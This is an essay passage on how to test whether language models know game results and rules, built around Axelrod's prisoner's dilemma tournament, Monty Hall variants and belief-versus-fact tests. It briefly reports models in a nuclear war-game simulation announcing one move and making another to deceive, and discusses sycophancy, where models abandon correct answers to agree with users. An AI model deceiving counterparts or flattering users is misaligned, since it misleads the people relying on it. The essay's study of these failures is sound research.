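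Practice is less likely to explain the results of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation of his own design. Each model had to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, and could announce one move and make another, which the models sometimes did to deceive. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever surrendered or gave in completely.

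The developers probably did not train their models on this simulation, though they may have used other war games. The training data presumably included a great deal of writing about deterrence and the Cuban missile crisis. It is much harder to judge whether the models played badly here than in rock-paper-scissors, because there is no record of what happens after a limited nuclear strike between two nuclear powers, and the simulation's rules determined what counted as success. A model could also state that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 and still use them in a game where nobody dies, as human players might.

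Persuasion has a clearer measure of success. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations came from the people being persuaded, so they are evidence against the idea that models can only write text that looks persuasive to a third party.

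It is less clear that the models learned this from reading, because training on human ratings resembles practice at persuasion more than it resembles practice at poker or nuclear strategy. Success with donors also doesn't show how the same systems would do against a negotiator, who would be trying to outwit them in a way that someone deciding whether to donate usually isn't.

### Whether bad play shows ignorance

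People often fail to act on what they know. A poker player may be able to explain why chasing losses is a mistake and still chase them after a bad night. Her friends would still have reason to think she knows better, because she gives good advice to others and avoids the mistake when she is rested.

Models, too, sometimes seem to play badly for reasons other than ignorance. Gemma 2 27B chose well once it had tried every button, and models that wrote out their reasoning lost most of their preference for particular letters. Neither change told the models how to play, so both should have made much less difference if bad play always came from ignorance.

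One way to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it is to test the parts of a task separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how far it uses them in the whole task. Suppose a model can count presses, average rewards and compare scores, but presses the wrong button when it has to do all three. The paper would attribute this failure to a lack of willingness to use its abilities. "Willingness" seems the wrong word if the model is just biased toward the letter A, but the distinction between having an ability and using it doesn't depend on that word.

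The comparison with people has limits. Frustration or hope can explain why the poker player ignores her own advice. A model may instead be influenced by a frequent word or a habit from post-training, which may affect its other answers as much as its moves. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models often answered wrongly even when the numbers they could state were accurate enough to give the right answer. These questions involved no game, so the inconsistency was between two statements rather than between a statement and a move.

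That is perhaps less surprising given that a model's moves are also text. A person describes a tennis serve with her voice and hits one with her arm, but a language model produces tokens both to describe a strategy and to carry it out. A knowing-doing gap in a model may therefore be one case of a more general problem, in which information that one prompt brings out has too little effect on the response to another.

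Bad play is stronger evidence against some kinds of knowledge than others. Losing at the prisoner's dilemma is almost no evidence that a model doesn't know who won Axelrod's tournament, and only weak evidence that it can't work out the equilibrium of a single game. It is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't know how to play well, at least under the conditions of the test, because there is little reason to credit a model with an ability it rarely shows in play.

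Conditional predictions are harder to judge. Suppose a model defects early in a long match against FRIEDMAN, the entry that never cooperates again after its opponent defects. The move does not show whether the model wrongly predicted that FRIEDMAN would return to cooperating, or correctly predicted the punishment and defected anyway.

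## What behaviour would count as evidence

A tester can learn more from a model's defection against FRIEDMAN by first asking the model what FRIEDMAN does after a defection. But the model could get a single answer right by guessing or by recalling a sentence. The seven tests below become harder to pass by guessing or recall, and each can start from the claim that Tit for Tat won.

### Asking in different words

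Fierro and colleagues point out that many studies credit a model with a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. A slightly harder test is to ask for the same fact in many ways. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, did this with the birth dates of 128 people who have Wikipedia pages. They combined five small changes to one prompt, such as "day" for "date", to make 32 versions. GPT-4, the best model they tested in 2023, was right 54.4% of the time, but 90.8% of the time for people whose date it gave identically in all 32 versions.

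Giving the same answer to every version of a question is a good sign that a model knows the answer, but not proof. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave the same date in every version for 20 people and was right about only one of them.

Tit for Tat is so famous that a model could pass a test by naming it whenever "Axelrod" and "tournament" appear together. A tester can check for this by including similarly worded questions with different answers, such as who came second in the second tournament.

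A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. Some of the models that Jacomy and Borra tested often didn't produce a date at all, and the question "Who won Axelrod's tournament?" is ambiguous because Axelrod ran more than one.

### Disagreeing with the model

Suppose the model names Tit for Tat as the winner and the user replies, "No, it was JOSS." Someone who knows who won should keep their answer unless given a good reason to change it. A model that never changes its answers would also pass this test, so the tester has to challenge wrong answers too.

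If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a tester can dispute every answer in the same words and count how many the model abandons. If it abandons 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it has given up half of each, so its firmness doesn't depend on whether it is right. If it abandons 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones, it has kept 90% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. Even this doesn't show that it has good grounds for its answers, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents also defended those falsehoods.

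Good reasons should also change a model's answer more than bad ones do. A model that calls Champion the second-strongest entry should reconsider when a user describes the bug in Champion's code. Models may be poor at judging such evidence. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that fringe scientific material can easily influence models' answers to scientific questions.

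The main cause of false failures is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training on human ratings can encourage. If a model agrees with a user that JOSS won but names Tit for Tat again in the next conversation, it still had the right information when it gave the wrong answer.

### Telling a user's belief from a fact

To handle disagreement well, a model has to keep what the user believes separate from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested this in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even when X is false. The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false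 belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. A model that couldn't tell beliefs from facts should have had trouble with other people's beliefs too.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) offers an explanation. Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models the same task with 18 expressions of belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt" it reversed. In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked whether the claim was true, which wasn't the question. On false claims, answers that followed such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers.

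When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. They conclude that the models had the ability but misunderstood the task. They are probably right about many of the errors. But the correct answer was always "yes", so the scores would also have risen if the instruction had only made the models more likely to answer "yes".

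If a user says "I believe that JOSS won. Do I believe that JOSS won?" and the model replies "No, Tit for Tat won", it fails the test, because the question is about the user's belief. But the model has also named the right winner despite the user's suggestion, which is the opposite of sycophancy, so the failure should not count as evidence that it doesn't know who won.

### Confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration would show that the model has some indication of which answers to trust, as a historian does when she is surer of who won a battle than of how many died.

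A model can be asked for the probability that Tit for Tat won the second tournament, and for the probability that it would win a rerun. The first answer should be close to 100%. The second should be much lower, because Tit for Tat won only about 63% of the reruns by Knight and colleagues. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Over many reruns, a model that always gave 99%, treating the original win as if it had been inevitable, would average about 0.36, and one that gave 63% would average about 0.23.

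A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 70% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated. A tester should therefore also check whether the model's confidence is higher when it is right.

Bad calibration can come from training incentives rather than ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing improves a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. An expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* cites an OpenAI study of this problem and suggests training models to be more cautious, though too much caution could make them less useful.

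The probabilities that a model gives to tokens can make it look less sure of the winner than it is. If it gives 50% to "Tit for Tat" and 40% to "Anatol Rapoport's program", it has put 90% on the same winner.

### Drawing consequences

Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. Similarly, a model that knows Tit for Tat won should be able to say that JOSS didn't, and that the winner cooperated on its first move.

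People have written down most of the obvious consequences of a contest's outcome, so a model could have learned each of them separately. A tester can avoid this by adding a new fact. For example, if a user has named her cat after the person who submitted the winning program to Axelrod's first tournament, the cat is called Anatol. No text about the tournament gives the cat's name, so the model can work it out only by combining the result with what the user has just said.

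A model that knows the winner can still fail because of the extra step. Suppose the user promises $10 for each letter in the winner's name, and the name has nine letters. The answer is $90, but models receive text as tokens rather than letters and may miscount. The tester should check that the model can do the same step when the prompt gives the name.

### The Monty Hall experiment

Changing the contest is a stricter test, because the familiar answer may now be wrong. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, tried this with the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. A car is in one of three boxes and there are goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another box and reveals a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining box, because switching wins whenever her first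 choice was wrong, which happens two times in three.

In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that such improvements come from changes in what people have written or from developers' manual corrections, not from better reasoning. But they also report a case that is hard to explain this way. In one of Collins's versions of the problem, the contestant can't see through the doors, but the goats leave droppings as they enter their boxes. ChatGPT solved it easily, though probably few people had discussed that version. Collins and Thorne admit that how the model did it "remains a puzzle".

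In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried another new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models they tested advised switching, and none considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. The researchers also got replies from 14 people and kept ten, all of which raised this possibility. Of the four replies they dropped, two gave no explanation and two disputed the solution to the original puzzle.

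The contrast is striking, but the comparison is small and uneven. One of the dropped replies was just "yes", which agrees with the models. The people had also just heard an explanation of the original puzzle, which may have made the new detail stand out. The prompt says the survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", so it isn't unreasonable to assume they want the car.

On that assumption, the models correctly predicted the results of switching, while two of the ten people wrongly gave the two closed boxes equal chances. The models left out what the players wanted. That omission matters a great deal for advice, but it is different from not knowing the game's outcome.

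Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse scenario within a year or two of publication, because the models would by then have text about it. Success would not show whether the models had learned the answer from that text or become better at reasoning, so a tester would need another version of the scenario to find out.

A familiar text that resembles the question can also mislead models. Collins and Thorne cite a test in which GPT-4o gave a dead cat a 50% chance of being alive after a day in a box with a nuclear isotope, presumably because the prompt resembled Schrödinger's thought experiment. They call this *overshadowing*. Models show a similar weakness in tests where they must predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that small changes to these tests often spoil models'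 performance.

### Judging games before anyone plays them

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail when a question is of a new kind that people haven't discussed in writing. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, a study by the cognitive scientist Katherine Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives reason to doubt that this is generally true. The researchers asked models and over 450 people to estimate the outcome of each of 121 board games, most of them new, before playing it.

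All the games were variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, players take turns on a strip of five squares and need three in a row. Every row of three includes the middle square, so the first player can take it and be sure of not losing. The second player can then take a square next to it, which leaves the first player only one possible row, and block that row on the next turn. The game is therefore a draw with good play.

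For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could approximate the result of perfect play, scored as 1 for a win by the first player, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 0.5 of this result.

| Who or what made the estimate | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| Simulated players choosing at random | 57% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 60% |
| People | 69% |
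| o3 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 88% |
| Program that searches ahead | 91% |

GPT-4, without written reasoning, did little better than an estimate from random play. GPT-5 did much better than people who were also new to the games. Nobody had published the games, so GPT-5 couldn't have remembered their results and must have worked out at least some of them. Collins and Thorne could reply, with some justification, that a variant of tic-tac-toe isn't a new kind of question. Researchers can read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which contained more analogies and attempted calculations than simulated play.

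GPT-5 was closer than o3 to the results of perfect play but further from people's estimates. A test that used people's answers as the standard, as the Monty Hall experiment did, would have counted this improvement as a decline.

These findings concern what follows from a game's rules, so they show that some models can work out general results for themselves. They don't show that reading alone is enough, because GPT-5 and o3 had also learned to reason in post-training.

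### Three changes to Axelrod's game

A tester can change the prisoner's dilemma in ways that have exact answers.

A tester can swap the names of the moves, so that both players get 3 points when they "defect" and 1 point when they "cooperate", and change the other scores to match. The game is the same, so a program that plays Tit for Tat should now open with "defect". A model that relies on the usual associations of the words will get this wrong. A model might also fail because it is biased towards a particular label, such as the preference for the letter A that Sobotka and colleagues found, so the tester should try several pairs of names.

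One test is to change the payoffs. Under Axelrod's points, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against Tit for Tat averages 2.5 a move, while always cooperating earns 3. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 points to 7, the alternating player gets 7, then 0, then 7, and so averages 3.5. Alternating is now the best way to play a long match against Tit for Tat. A model that has learned only that one should cooperate with Tit for Tat will miss this.

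Suppose each player occasionally mistakes the other's cooperation for defection, or the reverse. When two copies of Tit for Tat meet, one mistake starts alternating reprisals, during which each player averages 2.5 points per move. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a long enough match, the four combinations of moves become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points per move, however rare the mistakes are. The sample program in Axelrod's invitation mostly avoids these reprisals because it retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row.

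Game theorists have written a good deal about this weakness, so a model could pass by repeating that errors are bad for Tit for Tat. One way to check for this is to let players sometimes mistake defection for cooperation, but never the reverse. Two copies of Tit for Tat then cooperate throughout and earn 3 points each on every move, since neither defects first and there is no defection to misread.

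None of these calculations determines who would win a whole tournament under the new rules. The tester would have to run the tournament to find out. This is possible for the second tournament because its programs work again.

### Contests that ended after the training data

A model can't remember the winner of a match that took place after its developers collected its training text. If it predicts many such matches well, it has learned something that applies beyond the contests it read about. But a model that always names the favourite will do well when favourites usually win, so researchers should compare its forecasts with a simple rule or with betting odds.

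Leaked answers are the main way a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested. A search tool may return a page updated after the match. Developers may have added recent text in post-training without changing the announced cutoff date. The questions can also hint at the outcome, since someone who writes them after the event may ask about an obscure challenger only because the challenger won.

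Even a moderate leak can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model would predict 60% of 200 results correctly without any leaks, but 40 of the answers have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 136 out of 200, or 68%, which might put it ahead of a human forecaster. The safest method is to record every forecast before the contest ends and score it afterwards.

Failed forecasts are weak evidence of ignorance, because some contests are close to a coin toss. A historian can know who won at Cannae without being able to predict the next war.

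For Axelrod's game, the tester can set up a contest herself instead of waiting for one. She can ask several people to write new programs, show the model the code, and record its predicted ranking before running the tournament. If the model can't run code, it has no way to look up the answer.

### Acting on the answer

In the last test, the model plays the game itself. The tester first asks it what the opponent will do after each move, then checks whether its choices fit its predictions. Ordinary matches against Tit for Tat are a poor test because a model that post-training has made agreeable will cooperate anyway and look skilful. In the version with 7 points, however, constant cooperation is a mistake, so a model that correctly predicts Tit for Tat's replies and still cooperates throughout isn't using its predictions to maximise its score. It might have failed to calculate the better plan,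 or it might avoid exploiting opponents, so the tester should state the goal clearly.

A model could pass this test through practice, without the knowledge being tested, as the earlier results on games showed. Unusual payoffs and new opponents reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### What each view predicts

Some claims in the debate, such as Goddu and colleagues' claim that a model is only a tool, don't depend on these tests. The table gives the results that would best fit the versions of each view that have implications for behaviour.

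| Test | It has only words | It knows as a historian does | It has one kind of knowledge and lacks another |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewording** | Passes if the fact is famous | Passes | Passes with common wordings, less often with rare ones |
| **Pushback** | Says whatever usually follows an objection | Gives way only to good reasons | No clear prediction |
| **Confidence** | Follows how often people repeat a claim | Follows how good the evidence is | Reliable only on familiar subjects |
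| **Consequences** | Gets those that people have written down | Gets new ones too | Gets those like the ones common in training |
| **Changed contest** | Returns to the familiar answer | Copes if it has understood the rules | Copes with some changes but not others |
| **Later contests** | Does no better than a simple rule | No clear prediction | Does well where its world model is good |
| **Acting** | Plays badly without practice | No clear prediction | May play badly despite passing the other tests |

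The middle tests separate the three views best. A model could name Tit for Tat under any of them, and comparing a model to a historian implies little about how well it plays. GPT-5's estimates for new games are hard to reconcile with the view in the first column. The dead cat case fits that view better, but it also fits the view in the third column.

### Controls that isolate reading

A model that passes a test could have learned the ability in pretraining or in post-training. To find out what a model can learn from text alone, a tester can compare a base model with a post-trained version of the same model. A base model continues documents instead of answering questions, so the prompt should look like a document, such as a report that breaks off after "The winner of the first tournament was". A few completed examples in the prompt can establish the kind of answer expected.

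If the post-trained model passes and the base model doesn't, post-training may have taught it the answer or made information it already had easier to use. If both pass, post-training wasn't necessary. But even the base model may have learned from more than people's accounts of contests, because the pretraining text might include game records or solutions that other models produced.

Another control is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. A model whose training text ends in 1975 can't have read that Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournament, though it could have read about the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950. A tester could give it the rules and a description of each entry and ask it to predict the winner. The model would have to forecast the result, and the tester could check the forecast immediately because the tournament is already over.

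The most informative experiment would train two such models on the same old text, but one would also get Axelrod's reports in enough different wordings for it to store their contents. Only that model should be able to name the winner. The tester would then give both models the versions with swapped names, 7 points and one-way misreadings. If the model trained on the reports did better on these too, it would have learned something from them about how the game works, not just who won.

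Text dated before the cutoff can also contain later information. A scanned book from 1960 may have an introduction from 1995, and a web page may carry the date of its first version after years of edits. If researchers use a modern chatbot to write examples for post-training, those examples may include later facts. Testers can look for leaks by asking the model about unrelated events after the cutoff.

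A dated model can also fail because it is weak. Much less text is available in digital form from before 1975 than from the decades since, so the model may not have learned enough to follow the rules of the tournament. It should therefore first pass an easier test, such as working out the scores of a short game from the payoff table.
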